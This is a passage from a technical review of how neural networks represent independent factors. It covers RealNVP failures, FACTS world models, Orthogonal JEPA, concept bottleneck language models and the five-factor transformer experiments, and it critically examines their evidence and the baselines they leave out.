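A coupling layer can raise the likelihood by stretching its output by a large factor, but this works only if its shift has already predicted the values accurately. RealNVP's checkerboard pattern leaves the neighbours of every hidden pixel visible, and a pixel surrounded by black ones is probably black too. This rule works equally well for trousers and digits, so the model doesn't have to learn what either looks like.

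Kirichenko and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by making each layer predict one half of the image from the other, but the model learned a different shortcut. The first layer copied information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top half almost perfectly. This worked even for images of digits, although the model had trained only on images of clothing.

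A narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute the shifts and scales worked better. With a bottleneck of 50 or 10 dimensions, the model trained on clothing gave clothing much higher likelihoods than digits. The face model improved too, but still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces. Lack of capacity didn't cause the failure, since flows could separate two datasets when explicitly trained to do so.

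The largest improvement came from training the flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on pixels, because the classifier had already extracted the images' content. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers separated images like their training data from other images almost perfectly. A flow trained on the features of CIFAR-10 photographs did less well, scoring a random photograph above a random house number 73% of the time.

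A latent that mostly records how one pixel differs from its neighbours can't represent an object or its pose well, though Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test whether individual latents match named factors. Their results also show that even a strong inductive bias can favour the wrong structure.

Since then, researchers have increasingly applied flows to features another network has learned, as TarFlowLM does for text. Others now divide a predictive model's internal state into several vectors or subspaces instead of seeking independent coordinates. They hope each part will track one object or process, and they usually judge the model by how well it predicts.

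### Separate memories in FACTS

*FACTS* (Li, Laakom and colleagues, 2025) presents a world model, which predicts how an environment will change. The model's memory is a set of separate vectors called factors. Its input is also a set, such as readings from many sensors or features from different parts of a video frame.

At each time step, a routing mechanism decides which inputs matter to which memory vector. It compares every memory vector with every input, turns the results into weights, and gives each memory vector a weighted average of the inputs. The model then updates the memory:

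Zₜ = Aₜ ⊙ Zₜ₋₁ + Bₜ ⊙ Uₜ

Z is the memory, U is the routed input, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A controls how much of the old memory to keep, and B how much of the new input to add. For example, if one entry of a memory vector is 2, its routed input is 7, and A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Because the multiplication is entry by entry, this update doesn't mix the old contents of one vector into another.

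In the version the team tested, the routing compares the inputs with the initial memory instead of the latest one, so the computer can process many time steps in parallel. The team can refresh the initial memory as often as they like by cutting a long sequence into segments, and forecasts remained accurate across a range of segment lengths.

Li and colleagues prove that reordering the inputs doesn't affect the memory, and that reordering the initial memory vectors only reorders the results. The model can therefore follow a set of sensors even if their order changes. But the proof doesn't show that each vector will hold one true factor.

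The team compared FACTS with eight other forecasting models on nine datasets, including electricity use, weather and road traffic. FACTS had the lowest mean squared error, or tied for it, on six of them. On electricity its error was 0.166, against 0.170 for the next best model. On traffic its error was 0.472, against 0.414 for the best model. When the team shuffled the order of the traffic sensors during testing, the best model's error more than tripled, while FACTS's error hardly changed, as the proof guarantees.

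These forecasts give little evidence that separate factors help. On a dataset with seven variables, a model with a single, undivided memory vector had an error of 0.330, and a model with nine vectors had an error of 0.332. Each vector had 128 entries. The team didn't test a version without the routing mechanism, so it is unclear why the forecasts were good.

Videos provide better evidence of separation. FACTS was trained on artificial videos of several objects, without labels showing where the objects were. The test measured how well the parts of the picture that each memory vector accounted for matched the true objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. FACTS scored 0.75, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for two models designed for this task. Here the number of memory vectors did matter. Reconstructions improved as it rose to about 11, and the videos contained at most ten objects plus a background.

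The factors that FACTS learned depended on its training task. When it was trained to reconstruct video, its vectors picked out stationary objects as well as moving ones. When it was trained to predict future frames, they mainly picked out moving objects and merged the rest into the background. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to an extra path in the prediction model that could handle details that don't affect the motion.

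In another test, FACTS predicted how objects would move and collide, and its future frames looked closer to the real ones than those of earlier models. But a different, pretrained network had already separated the objects. FACTS predicted well in several domains and separated objects fairly well in artificial videos, but these results don't show that the separation caused the good predictions.

### Separate prediction branches in Orthogonal JEPA

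A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting a representation instead of raw data. One encoder processes what is visible, such as part of an image or a patient's history. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, processes the target, such as the hidden part of the image or the patient's later state. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first.

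Cui, Heng and Ouyang (2026), in *Orthogonal JEPA*, divide this prediction among several branches. A matrix Bₖ for each branch k extracts that branch's share of the target vector z:

zₖ = Bₖᵀz

Each branch predicts its own share, and the model combines the predictions into a complete vector. Without a further constraint, several branches could learn to predict the same easy part of the target. The training objective therefore includes an orthogonality penalty:

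Σₖ ‖BₖᵀBₖ − I‖² + Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖BᵢᵀBⱼ‖²

The first sum keeps the directions within each branch at unit length and at right angles to each other. The second keeps directions from different branches at right angles. For example, suppose two branches have one direction each, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, so the first sum is zero, but their dot product is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.36. The penalty falls to zero if the second direction becomes (0, 1). Two further terms keep each branch's targets and the encoder's outputs from becoming constant.

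The penalty makes the subspaces orthogonal but doesn't determine which orthogonal subspaces the branches learn. Suppose the target vector has language on its first axis and topic on its second. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) also have zero penalty, although each mixes language and topic equally. If the branches are flexible enough, the total prediction error is also the same, because rotating a vector of errors doesn't change its length. So neither term favours branches that match the true factors. Cui and colleagues note that orthogonality does not imply independence or disentanglement.

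They compared their model with a standard JEPA in five domains, keeping the data, encoder and training budget the same. These are some of the results:

| Task | Measure | Standard JEPA | Orthogonal JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify where and how an image changed | accuracy on unseen combinations | 0.572 | 0.581 |
| Predict over 1,000 kinds of clinical event | mean area under precision–recall curve | 0.711 | 0.718 |
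| Predict how cells respond to genetic changes | correlation | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Plan the movements of a simulated walker | return | 4.9 | 45.1 |
| Simulate water molecules for 100 steps | position error, in ångströms | 2.536 | 2.459 |

Orthogonal JEPA did better on every task, but usually by a small margin. The margin was larger on the walker, but those means come from only three training runs and the standard deviations are about 12. The results measure prediction or usefulness, not whether a branch holds a true factor. Cui and colleagues also didn't remove the components one at a time, so the gains could come from the orthogonality, from having several branches or from the terms that keep the outputs varied.

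The follow-up, *JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests the method on more systems. The method beat a standard JEPA on all ten tasks in one set of experiments on dynamics, including robot simulations, fluid equations and weather. Its advantage can shrink over time. In a test on a fluid equation with equal numbers of parameters, its error was 5.8% lower than the standard JEPA's after 20 steps and 3.2% lower after 50. In planning tests with matched models, the factorised model had higher average returns for two simulated bodies, but the standard model did better for a one-legged hopper.

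One experiment examined orthogonality separately by comparing orthogonal branches with an equally large set of unconstrained ones. The unconstrained branches overlapped heavily, and recombining their outputs by the simple rule that works for orthogonal branches gave a poor copy of the original vector. The orthogonal branches had almost no overlap and gave a nearly perfect copy. However, the analysis uses a procedure that makes the directions exactly orthogonal, so this result is largely guaranteed. The team doesn't report how well the unconstrained branches predicted, so the experiment doesn't show whether orthogonality improves prediction.

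To find out what the branches in the hopper model contained, they used a linear probe on one branch at a time to predict how each part of the body would move next. Each branch was best at predicting a different variable: foot angle, torso height, torso angle or leg angle. This looks like a division into factors, but each probe explained only 29–42% of the variance, and the team warns that one branch may hold information about several variables. Replacing any branch's output with its average made longer predictions worse, so the model used all four.

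In another analysis, the model learned from simulated orbits, and the frequencies in its representation followed Kepler's law relating the size of an orbit to its period. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, and the true value is −1.5. This result comes from a single run, and the team doesn't report the same analysis for a standard JEPA, which might have learned the law too.

### A missing comparison

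Researchers could test whether a built-in division is necessary by training a factorised model and a standard one on the same data with known factors, then checking which model keeps the factors in separate parts. Neither the FACTS experiments nor the two JEPA studies include this test.

*JEPA-Anything* compares a standard JEPA with a factorised one that has five branches, using a version of the video game Pong. The game's underlying variables are known, and the data include labels for which of them someone changed from outside, for example by moving a paddle. Both models had to predict the next state. The factorised model's error was 34.8% lower than the standard model's after a single change, and 12.9% lower when several variables changed in a combination that was absent from the training data.

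Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can recombine changes it has learned separately. If separate factors were the main reason for the improvement, though, we would expect the largest gain on new combinations, where the model needs to recombine them. But the gain there was much smaller. The standard model also had about the same error on new combinations as on single changes, so new combinations weren't especially difficult for it.

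More importantly, the team scored only the predictions. Since the variables were known, the team could also have checked whether each branch held one of them, and whether the standard model had separated them just as well on its own. Until someone checks this, the better predictions can't show that the built-in structure recovered the true factors.

### A separate action for each object

Some world models learn from videos with no record of the actions that caused the changes. They infer a latent action, a code for how one frame turned into the next. A single code for the whole scene becomes impractical when many things move at once, because it has to cover every combination of their movements, as a joint representation would.

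*Factored Latent Action World Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that divides the scene into factors and, for each one, infers a separate latent action and predicts the next state. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) uses this model as a baseline, with up to eight factors and 16 codes for each. With eight factors, the model can express about 4.3 billion combinations, though it only has to choose one of 16 codes for each factor.

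Wang and colleagues report more accurate predictions than earlier models with a single latent action, both in simulations and on real driving videos. People could also edit one part of a generated video while leaving the rest mostly unchanged, which is some evidence that the model represents the parts separately. These results don't establish that the inferred codes are the true actions, because a video of one car braking behind another doesn't show whether the second driver chose to stop or was forced to.

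A robot that learns from demonstrations may base its actions on something that happened to accompany the demonstrated ones, such as the colour of the table. *CausalWAM* (2026) adds a sparse path to a pretrained world model, which limits the latent variables that can influence the robot's actions. It proves that under this constraint, the variables that generate the actions depend only on those that caused the demonstrated actions. The result holds even if the relevant and irrelevant variables are correlated, which a design based on independent latents can't handle. The paper also reports more successful robot control and support for the theory on synthetic data.

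### Invertible networks fitted to trained models

Researchers can also impose factors on a model's representation after training. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) attach an invertible network to a hidden layer of an image model. The network converts the layer's vector into several blocks, one for each named concept and one for everything else. The conversion is reversible, so a researcher can change one block, convert the result back and run the rest of the original model on it. The original model keeps its accuracy because its weights don't change.

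The supervision comes from pairs of images that share a concept, which might show the same kind of animal in different poses. Training encourages the two images to have similar values in the animal block and independent values in the others. The prior for a single image is still factorial, but the pairs determine which information belongs in which block. This solves the problem of rotated latents in much the same way as GIN's labels do.

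Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2023) apply the idea to sentences in *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*. They start with an autoencoder that compresses a sentence into one vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. An invertible network then rearranges these vectors so that sentences with similar content in the same grammatical role form a cluster, for example sentences in which an animal performs the action. The method needs labels for who does what in each sentence. The rearranged space separated these categories better than earlier sentence autoencoders did and gave more control over the generated text.

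Both methods show that the information about a concept can be gathered in one place, but they are weaker evidence of how the original model arranged it. The invertible network may need a complicated nonlinear function to separate the concepts, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that one can find almost any structure in a network with a sufficiently complicated function. A successful edit is better evidence than a successful readout, because it shows that the original model responds to the change as intended.

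### Language models with named parts

A concept bottleneck is a layer built into a language model in which each unit stands for a concept that people have chosen, such as a text's topic or sentiment. The model learns these units from labelled examples and uses them to compute its output, so changing a unit should change the text accordingly.

A few named concepts can't represent everything a model needs to write fluent text, so Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, add unrestricted units alongside the ones assigned to those concepts. The model might also store the concepts in the unrestricted units, and changing a concept's assigned unit might then have little effect. To prevent this, the researchers train a classifier to detect the concepts in the unrestricted units and penalise the language model when the classifier succeeds. Any concept information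 that the classifier misses can remain in those units.

The loss of accuracy can be small. On text classification, their models performed about as well as standard ones, and sometimes better. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to three billion parameters on protein sequences. They report that perplexity was comparable to that of standard protein models, and that changing a concept unit altered the intended property of the generated proteins about three times as much as the alternatives did. TarFlowLM, which is designed to produce independent latents but doesn't tie them to named concepts, fell further behind an ordinary transformer.

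Concept bottlenecks avoid the identifiability problem because people choose the factors and supply the labels. For the same reason, they can't reveal factors that nobody thought to name. Those factors remain in the unrestricted units, where the design doesn't separate them.

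## Transformers trained on data with known factors

A concept bottleneck separates only the factors that people have named and labelled. Researchers can check whether an ordinary transformer separates factors without labels by training it on artificial data with known factors. Shai and colleagues did this to test their factored world hypothesis, the conjecture that transformers tend to give each factor its own orthogonal subspace even when a joint representation would predict better.

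### Five processes behind 432 tokens

Five independent hidden processes generated the data. Three were copies of Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step, Mess3 stayed in its current state 70% of the time and moved to each of the other two 15% of the time. It then emitted the symbol for its new state 60% of the time and each of the other two symbols 20% of the time. The other two processes were Bloch Walks, which emit one of four symbols at each step and whose predictive vectors lie in a disc.

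Each step therefore produced five symbols, or sub-tokens, which have 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations. The network received only a single number from 0 to 431 for the whole combination. For example, the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1 became token 200, and changing the last of them to 2 gave token 308. These tokens share four of their five sub-tokens, but the network started with an unrelated random vector for each, so it could learn that they were similar only from how they occurred in sequences.

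The transformers were small, with one to four layers and residual streams of 48 to 480 dimensions. The main results come from models with four layers and three attention heads, trained on short sequences. Training used ordinary next-token prediction, with nothing in the objective about factors. It used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so weight decay can't explain any orthogonality in the results.

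For these five factors, a direct-sum representation needs 10 dimensions and a joint representation needs 242.

### Counting dimensions and measuring overlap

Trained activations never lie exactly in a small subspace, so the team counted how many dimensions account for most of their variation. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Suppose the first four directions account for 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% of the variance. The first two account for 90% in total and the first three for 96%, so the activations have three dimensions by a 95% criterion. By the same criterion, the joint representation would have about 135 dimensions instead of 242, because the activations vary little along many of its directions.

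Because a low total doesn't show how the factors share the space, the team used a "vary-one" analysis, which fixes the sub-tokens of four factors and varies only those of the fifth. They recorded the activations for many sequences of the varying factor, subtracted their average, and repeated this for many settings of the other four. A principal component analysis of the pooled results then gave that factor's subspace.

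In a direct-sum representation, the activation is the sum of a vector for the first factor and a vector for the second. If the second factor is held fixed, its vector is the same in every activation, so subtracting the average removes it. The remaining variation is the same whatever value the second factor has.

In a joint representation, the direction of change when one factor varies depends on the states of the other factors. For example, with two factors of two states each, moving the first from its right state to its left changes the joint probabilities by [1, 0, −1, 0] if the second is certainly in its left state, and by [0, 1, 0, −1] if the second is certainly in its right state. Pooling these changes over many settings would therefore give more than one dimension for a factor that has only one. With the five factors in the experiment, a joint representation could spread each factor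 over as many as 2 × 81 = 162 dimensions, compared with two for a direct sum.

Two further measurements tested whether the five subspaces were separate. One added up the number of dimensions for each factor and compared the sum with the number of dimensions for all the vary-one data together (the union). If the sum is larger, some factors share directions.

Equality between the two numbers shows that the subspaces are distinct, but only roughly that they are at right angles. It is therefore weaker evidence of orthogonality than Shai and colleagues suggest. Two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions, and if activations vary equally along both, the 95% criterion counts two dimensions until the angle drops below about 26 degrees.

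The other measurement, subspace overlap, does test the angles. For two lines, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them. This is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 when the lines coincide. For planes and larger subspaces, it is the average of the squared cosines of the angles between their best-matched directions.

Even this number should be compared with a baseline, because randomly chosen planes are nearly orthogonal in a large space. Their average overlap is 2 divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.004 in a residual stream of 480 dimensions. In a space of only 12 dimensions it is about 0.17, so low overlap is more informative if all the factors lie in a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

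### Results for independent factors

A linear regression recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors from the trained network's activations, and its errors shrank as the next-token loss fell. Either form of storage would allow this, so the dimension counts are more informative.

| Measurement | Direct-sum prediction | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions for 95% of the variance | 10 | 11 |
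| Sum of the five factors' dimensions | 10 | 14 |
| Dimensions of the union | 10 | 12 |

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. During training, this number quickly fell below what the direct-sum representation requires, then rose and levelled off at 11, far below the 135 expected for a joint representation.

The vary-one data also started out highly entangled, with each factor using about as many dimensions as all of them together. By the end of training, the factors' separate dimension counts added up to only two more than the number they used together, which the team calls approximate but not exact orthogonality. The Bloch Walks seem to account for most of the excess over 10, since each took four dimensions to reach 95% of its variance.

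Overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only within each factor's first two principal components. Those two contained most of the variation, and projecting the activations onto them showed the expected triangles and discs. The overlap was substantial before training, so the network must have learned to separate the factors. Together with the count of about 12 dimensions, this is good evidence that the network stored the factors in separate subspaces rather than jointly.

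The separation began in the token embedding, the table of vectors that the network looks up before its first layer. The team measured the table's singular values, which give its extent along each of its main directions, and found that only about 12 were non-negligible. When the team plotted the 432 tokens along those directions, tokens that shared a sub-token formed groups, so the network had learned that tokens such as 200 and 308 were related. The untrained embedding showed no such grouping.

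The count of 12 matches the number of dimensions needed to represent the sub-tokens. Each Mess3 factor has three possible sub-tokens, which can be placed at the corners of a triangle in two dimensions. Each Bloch Walk has four, which can be placed at the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walks therefore need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions.

The 95% criterion can miss some joint information. Suppose a network stores two independent factors a and b, each either +1 or −1, in separate directions, and their product ab in a third direction at one-fifth of the scale. The first two directions contain 98% of the variance, so the criterion counts two dimensions, but a later layer could still recover the product by multiplying it by five. A linear probe for products of the factors' probabilities would test for this directly, because a pure direct-sum representation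 doesn't make such products linearly readable.

### Chains, wider models and recurrent networks

Conditional independence also allows factors to influence each other through their emitted symbols. To test this, the team arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each factor's sub-token selected the next factor's settings. For example, a second Mess3 process might change state 22% of the time after one sub-token from the first process and every time after another.

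The result was much the same. Regression recovered all five predictive vectors, and it took 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. However, the vary-one analysis doesn't work for a chain, because changing one factor's sub-tokens changes how later factors behave, so the evidence for separate subspaces is less direct.

Neither longer contexts (33 and 101 tokens) nor a wider residual stream (480 dimensions, almost twice what the joint representation needs) had a meaningful effect. A lack of space therefore does not explain the small number of dimensions the network used.

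The team also trained two kinds of recurrent network, which carry forward a single state vector. A plain recurrent network with a 32-dimensional state closely matched the transformers, with 10 dimensions accounting for about 95% of the variance. With a 64-dimensional state, it needed about 16 dimensions to account for the same share. An LSTM, a recurrent network with learned controls over what it keeps and discards, needed a similar number with a state of only 32 dimensions.

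These smaller networks had too few dimensions to represent all 242 joint dimensions. A plain recurrent network with 256 dimensions had enough, but its variance was still distributed much more like a direct-sum representation than a joint one. So recurrent networks also tend towards the direct sum, but less sharply than transformers. Shai and colleagues leave open why the architectures differ.

### What happened when noise tied the factors together

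In all these experiments, a direct-sum representation loses no information, so networks might learn it just because it is an efficient way to predict well. To test whether they would still learn it when it makes predictions less accurate, the team replaced a fraction ε of the tokens at random, which creates correlations between the factors that a direct-sum representation discards.

The experiments covered eight noise levels, from no noise to ε = 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to that low-dimensional form. With more noise, they then gradually spread into more dimensions. Even at the highest noise level, though, the final distribution of variance was closer to the direct-sum prediction than to the joint one.

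The team interprets this as evidence of an inductive bias. They argue that noise makes the direct-sum representation worse for prediction, so minimising loss alone would not lead a network to it. Yet the networks learned it first and moved away from it only under sustained pressure from training. The team therefore describes the direct-sum representation as an attractor, and the bias towards it as a property of the architecture.

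The direct-sum representation predicts worse under noise, but the difference can be tiny. The published settings are enough to calculate it for the second token in a sequence. With ε = 0.2, a predictor that tracks each factor but ignores the correlations between them has a loss about 0.0001 nats higher than the best predictor's. Ignoring the first token raises the loss by nearly 0.04 nats, several hundred times as much. With ε = 0.5, the increases are about 0.0001 and 0.006 nats. Ignoring correlations may increase the loss more for later tokens.

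Gradient descent usually starts with the changes that reduce the loss most quickly, and here those are the changes that track the individual factors. The network would therefore learn the correlations later even if it had no bias towards factors as such.

The early representation under noise may also not be a direct sum. The only evidence for the noisy runs is the number of dimensions, without the vary-one and overlap measurements that made the noise-free case convincing. In the noise-free run, the number of dimensions first fell below the 10 that a direct sum needs. This looks more like a general tendency to start with very few dimensions than a tendency towards the direct sum in particular.

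Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence for such a tendency in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made altered copies of a natural-language dataset that preserved interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order, such as pairs or triples. Their transformers learned the low-order interactions first and kept improving on higher-order ones after progress on the low-order ones had stopped. A correlation between two hidden factors depends on more pieces of evidence than the state of either factor alone, so we expect a network to learn it later. *Position* (2026) cautions that an apparent bias towards simple patterns may be a bias towards frequent ones, if the simple patterns in a dataset are also the most common.

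### An experiment with colours and shapes

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, found a similar order in a different task. Each input combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, and the network had to choose one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The inputs used several words for each colour and shape and included an arbitrary ID number. Nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" had more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

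Early in training, the last-layer vectors reflected the two factors, colour and shape. Inputs that shared either one had more similar vectors than inputs that shared neither, and in some models this pattern accounted for almost all of the structure. The pattern faded with more training, and the larger models approached an arrangement in which all inputs with the same label had the same vector and the vectors for different labels were all equally far apart.

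When the vectors reflect colour and shape separately, the eight labels vary in four dimensions, one for colour and three for shape. Eight equally spaced labels need seven dimensions. The network therefore moved from a compact arrangement based on factors to a larger one based on combinations, much as Shai and colleagues' networks did under noise.

This supports the claim that training tends to find factors early, even in models with plenty of capacity. But Zhao and colleagues found the same sequence in a much simpler model, which counts against attributing the tendency to the transformer architecture. The simpler model has no attention and only one hidden layer. It adds up its input words' vectors, scales the result to a fixed length and applies one output layer. They also prove that, under certain starting conditions, the first step of gradient descent moves this model's representations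 towards the factor structure. The shared words in the inputs and the training method are enough to produce the effect.

So networks do seem biased towards factors, in that they tend to learn them first. There is much less support for a stronger version of the factored world hypothesis, in which a network keeps the factors separate despite a real loss in accuracy. The two abstracts that ICML 2026 lists for the paper differ on this point. One describes "an inductive bias toward factoring at the cost of fidelity". The other omits this claim and reports that when noise or dependencies break the structure, models gradually use more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

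### An additive output layer

Another possible explanation for the low dimension count is that the output layer requires an additive code, whatever code the network would otherwise learn. Shai and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is an inference from the design of their experiment.

The token scores are a linear function of the transformer's last vector, and they have to match the logarithms of the token probabilities, apart from a constant added to all of them. If the sub-tokens are independent given the context, the probability of a token is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

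log p(token) = log p₁(first sub-token) + log p₂(second sub-token) + … + log p₅(fifth sub-token)

Two factors with two sub-tokens each are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first sub-token is 0 with probability 0.8 and the second is 0 with probability 0.6. The correct scores then have one part for each factor.

| Token | Sub-tokens | Probability | Part for first factor | Part for second factor | Score |
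|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.32 | 0.69 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0.12 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0.08 | −0.69 | −0.20 | −0.90 |

The numbers 0.69 and 0.20 change with the context, but the pattern of signs stays the same. The last layer therefore needs only two dimensions to produce every correct set of scores, rather than the three it would need for four unrelated probabilities.

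The same reasoning applies to the 432 tokens. The three sub-tokens of a Mess3 process have log probabilities that vary in two dimensions, once we ignore an added constant. Those of a Bloch Walk vary in three. Its four probabilities have the form

0.25 + 0.15u, 0.25 − 0.15u, 0.25 + 0.15v, 0.25 − 0.15v

where u and v are the coordinates of the predictive vector. The probabilities depend linearly on just two numbers, but taking logarithms bends this flat surface so that it extends into a third dimension.

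| What the last layer represents | Each Mess3 | Each Bloch Walk | All five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive vectors, stored separately | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Log probabilities of the next sub-tokens | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Predictive vectors, stored jointly | – | – | 242 |

The measured values of 11 and 12 fit the output-layer explanation at least as well as the predictive-vector explanation. A joint representation in the last layer would also be of little direct use. The output layer needs logarithms, which it can't compute linearly from joint probabilities, and it wouldn't use most of the 242 dimensions. This would explain why giving the network more room made no difference.

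The additive form of the scores may help explain the orthogonality. In the table, the first factor's signs are (+, +, −, −) and the second's are (+, −, +, −). Their entry-by-entry products sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the two patterns are orthogonal. The same is true for any two factors when the vocabulary has exactly one token for every combination of sub-tokens. A network could still represent the factors at other angles and compensate in its output weights, but orthogonal subspaces would be a natural result if the output layer treats the directions roughly equally.

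Other theoretical work supports parts of this explanation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if the log odds of a concept depend only on that concept, as they do for independent concepts, changing it moves the relevant part of the representation in the same direction whatever the other concepts are. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) studies classifiers trained with gradient descent and the same kind of loss as language models. It shows that for these classifiers to work reliably on new combinations of concepts, the concepts' vectors must add and be orthogonal. This result applies to models that already generalise in this way, and networks trained from scratch may not meet the condition.

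Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that the output strongly influences the final arrangement. The factor structure in their simple model disappeared when its vectors had a fixed length, because equal spacing then gave a lower loss. Without the fixed length, the structure remained to the end. In their transformers, the label-based arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while traces of the factors could remain in earlier layers.

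The chain of dependent factors doesn't resolve the question, because its log probabilities are still a sum with one term per factor. Once the earlier sub-tokens are known, each term depends only on that factor's predictive vector.

Noise changes the output as well as the predictive vectors. If 20% of tokens in the example with tokens A to D are replaced with a random one of the four, the probabilities become 0.434, 0.306, 0.146 and 0.114. Without noise, A was four times as likely as C, and B was four times as likely as D. With noise, these ratios are 2.97 and 2.68. Because they are no longer equal, two separate parts can't produce the correct scores, and the last layer needs a third dimension even if the network represents the hidden factors as independent. The extra dimensions under noise may therefore reflect the correlations between factors, the new shape of the output probabilities, or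 both.

The output-layer explanation has limits. The team measured the activations just before a final normalisation step, so the activations need not match the scores exactly. It also explains little about the intermediate layers or the token embedding. The embedding probably separates the sub-tokens for a related reason, since each factor's update depends only on its own sub-token. The network still has to infer the five sets of probabilities from the earlier tokens, which is hard when its input is only arbitrary numbers.

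### Separating predictive vectors from next-token probabilities

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because each factor's predictive vector in these data corresponds one to one with the probabilities of its next sub-token. In Mess3, for example, the probability of a sub-token is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of the matching hidden state, so the three sub-token probabilities determine the whole predictive vector.

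A linear regression could do nearly the same from the log probabilities. A Mess3 sub-token's probability lies between 0.26 and 0.48, and over that range its logarithm is nearly a linear function of the probability. The regression would therefore recover something close to the expected fractal even if the last layer held only the information needed to predict the next token.

In the mixture of two Mess3 processes that Ray and colleagues studied, the predictive vectors vary in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities vary in only two. The transformer represented all five, including distinctions that matter only for later tokens. But each sequence came from just one of the two processes, so this doesn't show whether a transformer would keep simultaneous factors apart in the same way.

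A better test would combine several factors whose predictive vectors have more dimensions than their next-token probabilities. The process that emits two random bits and then compares them could supply such factors. The expected number of dimensions would then differ between separate predictive vectors and an additive output. Measuring every layer, instead of mainly the last, would also show where any separation occurs.

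Varying the vocabulary would also be useful. The 432 tokens include every combination of sub-tokens exactly once, which makes the factors' contributions to the scores orthogonal. English has no separate version of each word for every combination of topic, tone and speaker. If the orthogonality depends on a complete vocabulary, it may be weaker in models of real text.

No independent group appears to have repeated the five-factor experiments yet. Zhang and Marin-Llobet cite them and describe the factor subspaces as approximately orthogonal. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* is the closest outside test on more natural text, but it involves only one hidden variable. Its best layer gave an R² of 0.49 for the probabilities of the eight states and 57.7% accuracy for the current state, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. This suggests that predictive vectors also appear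 in less artificial data, though much less cleanly. It doesn't test whether several of them occupy separate subspaces.

### The missing architecture baseline

Shai and colleagues did not train any architecture with built-in factors, such as *NICE* or FACTS, on their data. Astera's *factored-reps*, the code repository for the experiments, lists runs for the independent factors, the chain, the eight noise levels, wider transformers, longer contexts and recurrent networks.

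The experiments therefore show that separate subspaces can appear in this setting without a special architecture, but not how this result compares with what such an architecture would produce. A model with five separate memory vectors might learn the same factors with less overlap or from less data. It might also divide them wrongly, for instance by putting two processes in one vector and splitting a third across two vectors.

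*NICE* would be an awkward baseline because it needs continuous data and aims for independent coordinates. FACTS is a closer match because it updates several memory vectors over time. Researchers could give it the same 432 tokens and compare its next-token loss, the number of examples it needs, and the overlap between its factors with those of an ordinary transformer. They could then add noise to see whether dividing the memory in advance prevents FACTS from learning the correlations that the transformers seemed to learn late in training.

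## Training experiments that found overlapping or scattered structure

The five-factor transformers learned from data in which every factor kept changing, and they had far more dimensions than they needed. Other training experiments lacked one or both of these conditions, and some produced much less orderly networks. The least orderly were networks that each draw a single picture.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

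*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Any hidden unit's activations can be drawn the same way, so we can see what every part of the network computes.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures without a set target. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the networks that generated the chosen pictures, sometimes adding units and connections. A symmetrical pattern appeared early in the skull's ancestry, then something like a face, and only later the skull.

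The team made the second network by rewriting the evolved one as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, then replacing its weights with random ones. They trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The architecture allowed the evolved solution, so training could have found it. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

The hidden units of the two networks differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular, finely detailed patterns.

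The team then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the mouth's width and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke its symmetry. The team chose the best examples from each network to publish, but also released the full set.

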